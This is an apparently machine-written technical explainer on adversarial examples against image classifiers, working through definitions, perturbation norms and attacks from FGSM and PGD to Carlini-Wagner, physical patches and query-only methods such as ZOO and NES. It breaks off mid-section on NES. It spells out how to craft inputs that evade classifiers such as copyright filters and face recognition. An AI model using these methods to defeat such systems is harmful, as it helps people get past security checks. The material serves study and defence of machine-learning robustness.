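# Adversarial Examples Against Image Classifiers and Their Relation to Model Extraction

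## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, someone changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Security researchers care about adversarial examples because classifiers now do jobs in which someone can gain from an error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video until an automatic copyright filter no longer matches it. Other researchers study adversarial examples as a puzzle about learning, since the same networks do very well on ordinary test images.

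### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, each stored as one number that researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel. The most widely used version of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

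The network passes the numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Its last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The label is the class with the highest probability.

A classifier small enough to work through by hand has the same parts. Each image has two pixels, a and b, with values between 0 and 1. The classifier labels an image positive when the score 3a + 4b − 3.5 is above zero and negative otherwise. The image (0.7, 0.6) scores 2.1 + 2.4 − 3.5 = 1.0, so its label is positive. If the score is the positive logit minus the negative logit, softmax gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

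The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. The gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each input number rises. For the score of the two-pixel classifier, it is the pair of weights, (3, 4), so an increase of 0.01 in a adds 0.03 to the score and the same increase in b adds 0.04. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels so that the loss rises. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For the two-pixel classifier, it is the straight line 3a + 4b = 3.5, which runs through (0.5, 0.5). In a deep network, it is a complicated surface in a space with thousands of dimensions.

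### The definition

Let f(x) be the label that the target model, the classifier under attack, gives to an image x, and suppose that f(x) is the true class y. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it meets four conditions:

1. f(x′) ≠ y, so the target model misclassifies it.
2. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: the size of the change, measured in a stated norm, stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget.
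3. Every pixel value of x′ lies between 0 and 1, so that x′ is still an image.
4. The true class of x′ is still y.

This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label is enough. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t beforehand, and the first condition becomes f(x′) = t. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who needs the system to return the name of a person with access, not just any wrong name.

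Papers often leave the fourth condition implicit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make it explicit in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with a labelling oracle, an ideal function that returns the true class of any image, or "garbage" if the image has none. The standard definition then assumes that no change within the budget alters the oracle's output.

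Researchers have no agreed definition of an adversarial example. Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers a broad definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The attacker doesn't have to begin with an existing image or limit the size of the change. The input doesn't have to succeed either, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition. Most research on image classifiers still uses a narrower definition, which limits how much the attacker can change a starting image and is much easier to test automatically.

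### Norms and budgets

A norm summarizes the changes to all the pixels in one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values that differ. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows every value to change at once by up to 8 steps in either direction.

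Each norm permits a different kind of distortion. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) compare the effect of L2 and L-infinity limits to a slight blur over the whole image, whereas a limit that favours few but large changes produces something like salt-and-pepper noise. An L0 limit is of the second kind.

The two-pixel classifier allows an exact comparison. Nobody can recognise an object in two grey pixels, so we stipulate that the true class is positive for (0.7, 0.6) and for every image in the table.

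| Change to (a, b) | New image | Score | Label | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.15, −0.15) | (0.55, 0.45) | −0.05 | negative | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2 |
| (0, −0.26) | (0.70, 0.34) | −0.04 | negative | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 |
| (+0.15, −0.15) | (0.85, 0.45) | 0.85 | positive | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2 |

Only the first row is an adversarial example under an L-infinity budget of 0.15, and only the second is under an L0 budget of one pixel. A claim that a model "resists" adversarial examples therefore means little without a stated norm and budget. The perturbation in the third row is exactly as large as the one in the first, but it does not cause a misclassification because its two changes move the score in opposite directions.

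The first row only just crosses the boundary, but an attacker can go further. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can reach the image (0.4, 0.3), which has a score of −1.1. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. The smallest change that flips the label measures how sensitive a model is, but an attacker who can make a larger change will aim for a high-confidence error.

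### Ordinary errors, noise, odd pictures and poisoned data

In the narrow sense, an adversarial example starts as an image that the model classifies correctly and is then altered so that the model misclassifies it. If a classifier has 98 per cent accuracy on test images, the 2 per cent it gets wrong are not adversarial examples in this sense, because nobody altered them and the model did not classify them correctly to begin with.

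Random noise is not chosen to cause errors, and it causes far fewer than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained three small networks on MNIST, each with about 2 per cent error on clean test images. Random noise with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel left the error between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent. Perturbations of the same typical size, computed for a given network, raised that network's error to 100 per cent. In another comparison, the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right.

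It is harder to decide whether an unaltered photograph of an unusual scene is an adversarial example. Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned only the tag "material", although his family could tell that it was fruit. The photograph is an adversarial example under his own broad definition because he looked for a setting that would make the model fail. It does not meet the narrow definition because there is no clean original to measure its distance from.

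In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model is already faulty, whereas an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged and alters only its input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks separately. "Evasion" is an older name for attack by adversarial example.

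### When the change alters the true class

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a small change to an image can violate the fourth condition. They turned an MNIST image of a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. A model that still answers "3" is now wrong. If it switches to "5", it is right, but a test of only the first three conditions would count the switch as a successful attack.

To measure how often a perturbation within the budget changes the digit people see, researchers altered MNIST images with an automatic search procedure and by hand, then showed them to 40 people. They counted a change of class if at least 70 per cent of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit. The automatic procedure changed the class of 21 per cent of images within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and 37 per cent within 0.4. When one of the researchers edited the digits by hand within 0.4, the figure was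 88 per cent. Budgets of this size were standard for MNIST at the time, so the assumption that such perturbations preserve the true class failed in published benchmarks. This affects how robust accuracy can be interpreted.

The L2 norm has a similar defect. Goodfellow searched MNIST, leaving out the 1s, for the closest pair of images from different classes and found a 4 and a 9 at an L2 distance of 2.83. A 4 and a noisy copy of it, still plainly readable as a 4, were 4.8 apart. L-infinity did better in this comparison, with 0.3 for the noisy copy and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits. But that margin is narrower than it looks, because an image halfway between two digits that differ by 0.76 is within 0.38 of both, and at most one of the two labels can be right for it. An attacker can make such in-between images even though datasets contain few of them.

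A change with a small L2 norm can also alter the correct label of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original, and the noise was imperceptible. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. A budget of 8/255 is well below that, so the assumption that the correct label stays the same is more plausible there, though not proven for every image.

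A perfect measure of distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one could classify a new image without error by taking one labelled example of each class and finding which is nearest to the image.

Researchers still use norms because benchmarks have to score thousands of altered images that no person has labelled. Goodfellow describes the norm ball, the set of all images within ε of a known one, as a way to apply the known image's label to its neighbours. He argues that ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, whether or not people can see the change. He also says that the norm ball is a game for basic research. Real attackers work under other limits, which Gilmer and colleagues sort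 by what the attacker has to preserve. Someone pirating a boxing match, for example, must keep it watchable but can crop the frame openly, since the viewers are on the pirate's side. Other attackers need only avoid suspicion, and some face no restriction on the input.

### What the attacker can observe

How hard it is to find an adversarial example depends on what the attacker can learn about the target model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the weights and can compute gradients. For the two-pixel classifier, that means knowing the numbers 3, 4 and −3.5. With score access, the attacker can only submit images and read the output scores. The image (0.7, 0.6) scores 1.0 and (0.71, 0.6) scores 1.03, so the first weight is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. With label-only access, both queries return "positive", and the attacker learns little until a label flips. If the attacker keeps lowering b, the label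 changes from positive at (0.7, 0.36) to negative at (0.7, 0.34), so a point of the decision boundary lies between them.

Many papers use "black-box" for any access short of white-box. Goodfellow notes that authors use the word inconsistently, sometimes for attackers who can query the model and sometimes for those who can't. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and usually has a fair idea of the classes and the kind of pictures in the training set.

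### Origins in spam and malware filters

Crafting adversarial examples is a practice older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025 per cent of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector.

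That attack was suited to linear models. Later the same year, both men co-authored *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, posted online in 2017), which attacked nonlinear models directly. The method followed the gradient of the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. Against a linear detector of malicious PDFs, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough. Nonlinear detectors withstood more changes but also failed. On MNIST, the same method turned a 3 into an image that a linear classifier labelled a 7, though the image looked only faintly like a 7. When the attacker had no access to the PDF detector's weights and had to train a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector, evasion succeeded only slightly less often.

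According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues came across the same phenomenon while trying to see what deep networks had learned. They used an optimisation method called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible. They found such changes for every image they tried, in every network they studied, including AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate half of the data. In their MNIST comparison across designs, error on images made to mislead another network ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair of models.

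The stand-in that Biggio and colleagues trained on the detector's answers is a product of model extraction, a second kind of attack. Model extraction reconstructs a target model's behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries. It produces a copy, which may reproduce the target exactly or only imitate its labels, whereas an evasion attack produces a single misclassified input.

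## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to choose which pixels to change. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel in one backward pass. The attacker does this calculation between one and about 200,000 times per image, depending on the attack. Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, while others fix the perturbation budget and raise the loss as far as they can within it.

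### L-BFGS and the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues wrote their search as a minimisation problem: find the r with the smallest L2 norm such that x + r is a valid image that the model assigns to a target class t. For the two-pixel classifier, the smallest r leads to the nearest point on the boundary 3a + 4b = 3.5. Its length is the image's score divided by the length of the gradient, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The image (0.7, 0.6) has a score of 1.0, so it is 1.0/5 = 0.2 from the boundary, and the nearest boundary point is (0.58, 0.44).

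No such formula exists for a deep network, and a gradient method cannot work with the condition f(x + r) = t directly, because the label is constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t)

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the model gives class t a higher probability. If c is too large, the solution stays so close to the original image that the label does not change, while a very small c changes the label but alters the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest change that works. L-BFGS, the solver that gave the attack its name, uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves. The result would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). Because a neural network's loss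 is not convex, the attack finds a small change but not provably the smallest.

On AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than 2 of the 255 steps in an image file. The network gave the label "ostrich" to every altered photograph printed in the paper. But the search was slow, taking more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a laptop, according to *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015).

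### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed an L-infinity budget ε in advance and looked for the change within it that raises the loss most, rather than the smallest change that causes a misclassification. To find it, they approximated the loss as linear near the image.

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the image x, with one entry per pixel value. For a small change η, the linear approximation is

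L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The L-infinity budget allows each ηᵢ to take any value from −ε to +ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign step raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient g. It changes pixels with little influence on the loss as much as those with a lot, because L-infinity limits only the largest change to any pixel. Under an L2 budget, the best step would be proportional to g. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the sign step instead of adding it.

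For the image (0.7, 0.6), the loss is 0.31 and its gradient is (−0.81, −1.08), which is the weights (3, 4) multiplied by −0.27, where 0.27 is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. Both components are negative, so FGSM with a step of 0.15 subtracts 0.15 from each pixel and produces the earlier adversarial example (0.55, 0.45). Each unit of ε lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the smallest L-infinity budget that reaches the boundary is 1.0/7 = 0.143. The linear approximation puts the new loss at 0.60 instead of the true 0.72, but this error doesn't affect the attack because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. For any linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the change that increases the loss most within the budget.

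The attack needs only one backward pass. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, at which Goodfellow and colleagues say people can still read the digits, the error rate of a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple step as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The attack also made adversarial training practical because it takes so little computation.

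Against a deep network, however, the direction of the first step can be wrong farther from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM failed to cause an error on some images, even with a very large ε.

### Repeated steps: the iterated method and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

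xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current image, and "clip" brings every pixel back to within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. They set α to 1/255 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, with ε measured in units of 1/255. An ε of 8/255 therefore takes 10 gradient computations, and 16/255 takes 20. Taking several steps gains nothing on the two-pixel classifier, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere and three steps of 0.05 end at (0.55, 0.45) again.

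Iterating the attack made a large difference on a deep network. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy at a budget of only 2/255, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32/255. It fell towards zero at larger budgets, partly because the changes made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. The iterated attack caused more errors with finer perturbations. Because ImageNet has many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tested a version that targeted the class the model considered least likely for each image, and it made the model misclassify most images even at small budgets.

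The difference between FGSM and the iterated method is clearest when the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should give. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave each ImageNet photograph a random target class and tried FGSM with a range of ε values. FGSM reached the target for 2 per cent of the images, whereas the iterated method reached it for 99 per cent.

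*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used almost the same update and called it projected gradient descent, or PGD. The descent is on the negative of the loss, so the attack still increases the loss. After each step, PGD projects the image onto the norm ball by moving it to the nearest point within the budget. For L-infinity this is the same as clipping, and for L2 it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. PGD also starts each run at a random point in the ball instead of at the original image, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the result with the highest loss.

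Restarts matter if some runs get stuck at a poor local maximum, where no small step raises the loss. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, in directions almost at right angles, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

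These experiments led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist that gradient methods rarely find. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that maximize a function other than the training loss. PGD nevertheless became the usual source of examples for adversarial training, and variants of it are part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness.

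### Few pixels: JSMA

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). While FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel a little, JSMA changes a few pixels as much as necessary, which corresponds to the L0 norm. The attack is named after the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's output changes as each pixel value rises.

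JSMA changes two pixels at a time. For each pair, α is the sum of the two pixels' Jacobian entries for the target class, and β is the sum of their entries for all the other classes. If α is positive and β is negative, raising both pixels increases the target class's score and decreases the combined score of the others. Among such pairs, the attack picks the one with the largest −αβ, sets both pixels to their maximum value and recomputes the Jacobian. It stops when the model returns the target class or the number of altered pixels passes a set limit.

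In the two-pixel classifier, b has the larger weight. An attack limited to one pixel would therefore set b to 0, and the score would fall to −1.4. Reducing b by 0.25 would be enough to reach the boundary, but under L0 the larger change counts the same.

JSMA reached the chosen class in 97.10 per cent of attempts against LeNet, an early digit-reading network, and changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average. That is about 32 of the 784 pixels, or 16 pairs, so the attack needs about 16 Jacobians per image. Each image took less than a second. But the amount of computation grows quickly with image size because the attack compares all pairs. Carlini and Wagner calculated that an Inception image, with 299 × 299 × 3 values, would require about 2³⁶, or nearly 70 billion, operations at every step. When they tried single pixels instead of pairs, the success rate dropped sharply, and they reported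 that JSMA failed completely on ImageNet.

### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

DeepFool returns to the smallest L2 change but avoids the slow search over c. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from the case in which the answer is known. If the score s is linear with gradient w, the shortest route to the boundary is

r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For the image (0.7, 0.6), the formula gives a change of −(1.0/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. For a deep network, DeepFool computes the score and gradient at the current image, treats the network as linear, and moves to the boundary of this linear model. It repeats this from each new image until the label changes. The formula gives a change that only reaches the boundary, so the attack finally lengthens the total change by 2 per cent. In the two-pixel example, this lowers the score from 0 to −0.02.

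With more than two classes, the current class has a boundary with each of the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary as the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, then moves the input towards the nearest one. It needs a gradient for every class it compares, but fewer than three rounds were usually enough. The attack is untargeted, since the new label depends on which boundary is nearest. The same method works for L-infinity if the attacker instead uses a sign step of size s(x)/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For the two-pixel classifier, the step size is again 1.0/7 = 0.143.

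Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three attacks by dividing the L2 norm of the average change by that of the image. For FGSM, they chose the smallest ε that caused errors on 90 per cent of images.

| Network and data | FGSM | DeepFool | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
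| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.047 (80 ms) | 0.0019 (800 ms) | no figure |

DeepFool matched or slightly improved on L-BFGS in a fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount its L-infinity limit allows, which makes the total change large in L2. But even when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in L-infinity, FGSM's changes were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

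A poor attack can also mislead people judging a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples. Its robustness improved greatly when measured with FGSM, but measurements with DeepFool showed a smaller improvement, after an initial loss that the FGSM measurements did not show. Researchers who copy models also use DeepFool to choose their queries, because it stops just past the decision boundary.

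### Defensive distillation and vanishing gradients

Defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and four co-authors published in 2016, appeared to stop all of these attacks. The defender trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before they enter the softmax, then records the probabilities it gives each training image, for example 80 per cent for a 7 and 20 per cent for a 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again with its logits divided by T, and uses it without the division. With T = 100, the success rate of JSMA on MNIST fell from 91 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

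Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks had failed mainly for numerical reasons. The second network learns logits about T times larger than usual so that it can produce confident probabilities despite the division by T. In their experiment, the sum of the absolute logits rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. Once the defender removes the division, the softmax saturates, returning almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest.

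Multiplying the score of the two-pixel classifier by 100 has the same effect. The score becomes 300a + 400b − 350, and the decision boundary does not move. The image (0.7, 0.6) now scores 100, and its positive probability differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this probability to 1, so the computed loss and its gradient are both 0. FGSM uses the sign of this gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged. But the gradient of the score itself is (300, 400), which has the same signs as before. Moving each pixel by 0.15 against those signs gives (0.55, 0.45), which scores −5. Researchers use the term gradient masking for a defence like this, which hides the gradient without moving any image further from the boundary.

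An attacker who knows why defensive distillation weakens the gradients can restore them by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made this change to JSMA, replaced its product −αβ with a difference, and chose one pixel at a time. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86 per cent of images against an ordinary network, but they caution that they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

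Saturation does not account for every failure. The original JSMA already used logits, and it failed on distilled networks because it treated all changes in the logits as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if it also raised the least likely class's logit by 15, although the second change has almost no effect on the probabilities. Larger logits made such mistakes more frequent. FGSM still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

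### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack that Carlini and Wagner then built goes back to the minimisation problem of L-BFGS and replaces the parts that had caused trouble. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

where f now stands for this penalty and Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner maximum is the highest logit among all classes other than the target t. With κ = 0, the penalty is positive as long as some other class is ahead of the target and zero once the target has caught up. From then on, only the distance term counts. A larger κ requires the target to lead by a margin, which produces errors with higher confidence.

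If the target is "negative", the penalty for the two-pixel classifier equals the score, 3a + 4b − 3.5, wherever the score is positive. With c = 0.05, the minimum is at a change of (−0.075, −0.1), where the score is still 0.375. With c = 0.08, the change reaches (−0.12, −0.16), the boundary point that DeepFool also finds. A larger c gives the same result for this classifier. In a deep network, if c is too large, the first steps mostly reduce the penalty and do little to keep the change small, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works.

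To keep the pixels valid, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjust w instead of the pixel, using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. When they compared penalties, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image. That was more than necessary, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5 per cent of the best result.

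Logits help even when the softmax has not rounded to exactly 1. Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties, and the worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one L-BFGS had used. It produced changes up to three times as large as those from the best penalty. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near an original image and about ½ near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was about a million times too large by the end. Logits change almost linearly along the way, so one value of c can work throughout.

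Carlini and Wagner also adapted the attack to the other two norms. For L0, they run the L2 attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least, fix it at its original value and repeat until the attack fails. For L-infinity, they penalise every change above a threshold that they gradually lower, because penalising only the largest change makes the search swing back and forth between pixels.

All three versions succeeded on every image that Carlini and Wagner tried. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the L0 version changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the better form of JSMA. When the attacker could take the easiest wrong class, the L2 version needed a change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. The computationally heavy search helped much less in L-infinity. With random targets, it needed a change of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the iterated sign method, and with the easiest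 target the older method did slightly better. On Inception v3, an average change of 0.004, about one step on the 0-255 pixel scale, was enough to produce some wrong label, and 0.01 was enough to produce the class the model ranked least likely.

The attack also succeeded every time against defensive distillation. The average L2 change for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image is only about 3 steps out of 255 per value.

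### Universal perturbations, patches and printed objects

All the attacks so far compute a separate change for each image and assume that the attacker can set every pixel exactly. A universal perturbation removes the need for a separate change. It is a single change v, within a norm budget, that makes the model misclassify most images when added to them. Such a change is easy to find for a linear model, because the gradient is the same for every image. The change (−0.2, −0.2) lowers every score of the two-pixel classifier by 1.4, so it flips any positive image that scores below 1.4, provided that neither pixel starts below 0.2. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image. The attacker can average the gradients over a collection of images, or go through the images in turn, use DeepFool to extend v wherever it does not yet work, and project v back into the budget each time. The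 attacker can then attack a new image by adding v to it, without computing any more gradients.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels in one region to any values, without staying inside a norm ball, but cannot change the other pixels. Covering pixel b of the two-pixel classifier with black leaves a score of 3a − 3.5, which is at most −0.5, so the classifier labels every image negative. To make a patch for a deep network, the attacker pastes it into many pictures at different places and sizes, averages the gradients and updates only the patch. The patch is visible, and the patched image is an adversarial example only if the object that determines its true class is visible too. Kurakin and colleagues describe a related attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues, who made large changes to the pixels on the frames of a pair of glasses and left the rest of the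 image unchanged.

An attacker who has to go through a camera can't set exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work under this constraint. They computed examples for Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light and gave the cropped photographs to the same network. The network still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs, although the attacks made no allowance for the camera. FGSM images remained adversarial more often than iterated ones. Iterated attacks are stronger when the images go directly to the network, but their finer patterns depend more on exact pixel values.

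Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker who models the camera should do better. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the room for such additions as a key advantage of treating an attack as an optimisation problem. The standard method is expectation over transformations, which maximises the average loss over a range of conditions:

maximise E[L(T(x′), y)] over x′

Here T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a new viewpoint, and E is the average over its possible values. At each step the attacker draws a sample of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves x′ along the average. A step with thirty transformations takes thirty times as much computation as a step with one. Averaging reinforces details that work from most angles and tends to cancel those that work from only one. For a solid object, x′ is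 the colouring of its surface and T produces a picture of it from a random position.

Such an attack also needs a larger budget, as the two-pixel classifier shows. The adversarial example (0.55, 0.45) scores −0.05, and a photograph of it only 1.5 per cent brighter would score above zero and be labelled correctly again. To keep the example misclassified under brightening of up to 10 per cent, the attacker has to move it to (0.51, 0.41), which raises the L-infinity change from 0.15 to 0.19.

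## Attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can't see the target model's weights can't run backpropagation through it, but may still be able to submit images and record the outputs. The main difficulty is the number of queries needed per image. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions for an image filter from the company Clarifai. A service can also limit the rate of queries or treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the service returns scores or only a label.

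### Finite differences: ZOO

With score access, an attacker can measure the gradient instead of computing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise and lower one pixel value by a small amount h and compare the results:

gᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

F is the function that the attacker wants to change, eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. For the two-pixel classifier, four such queries give both weights, 3 and 4.

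ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) uses these estimates in the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack needs logits, but a service is more likely to return probabilities. The logarithms of the probabilities work as well, because softmax divides every class's exponential by the same total, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. For the input (0.7, 0.6), the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and their logarithms differ by 1.0, which is the original score.

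Large images require many queries because each pixel value takes two. A full gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 536,406 for the 299 × 299 colour images that Inception v3 accepts. A hundred gradient steps on Inception would take more than 50 million queries, whereas a white-box attacker can compute each gradient with one backward pass.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, and update those before picking the next 128. For large images they also search for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203.

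The untargeted attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image. Its average L2 change was 1.50 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.48 and 0.18 for the white-box original. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 88.9 per cent of images within 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, but the average change was three times that of the white-box attack. Targeted attacks were harder still, and getting an image of a bagel classified as a "grand piano" required refining the coarse grid twice. That attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or nearly 3.9 million queries.

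### Random directions: NES

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising a function without derivatives:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction, σ is a small step, and the sum runs over n directions. The attacker measures how fast F rises along each direction, multiplies the direction by that rate and averages the results. PGD then takes a step using the sign of the estimate.

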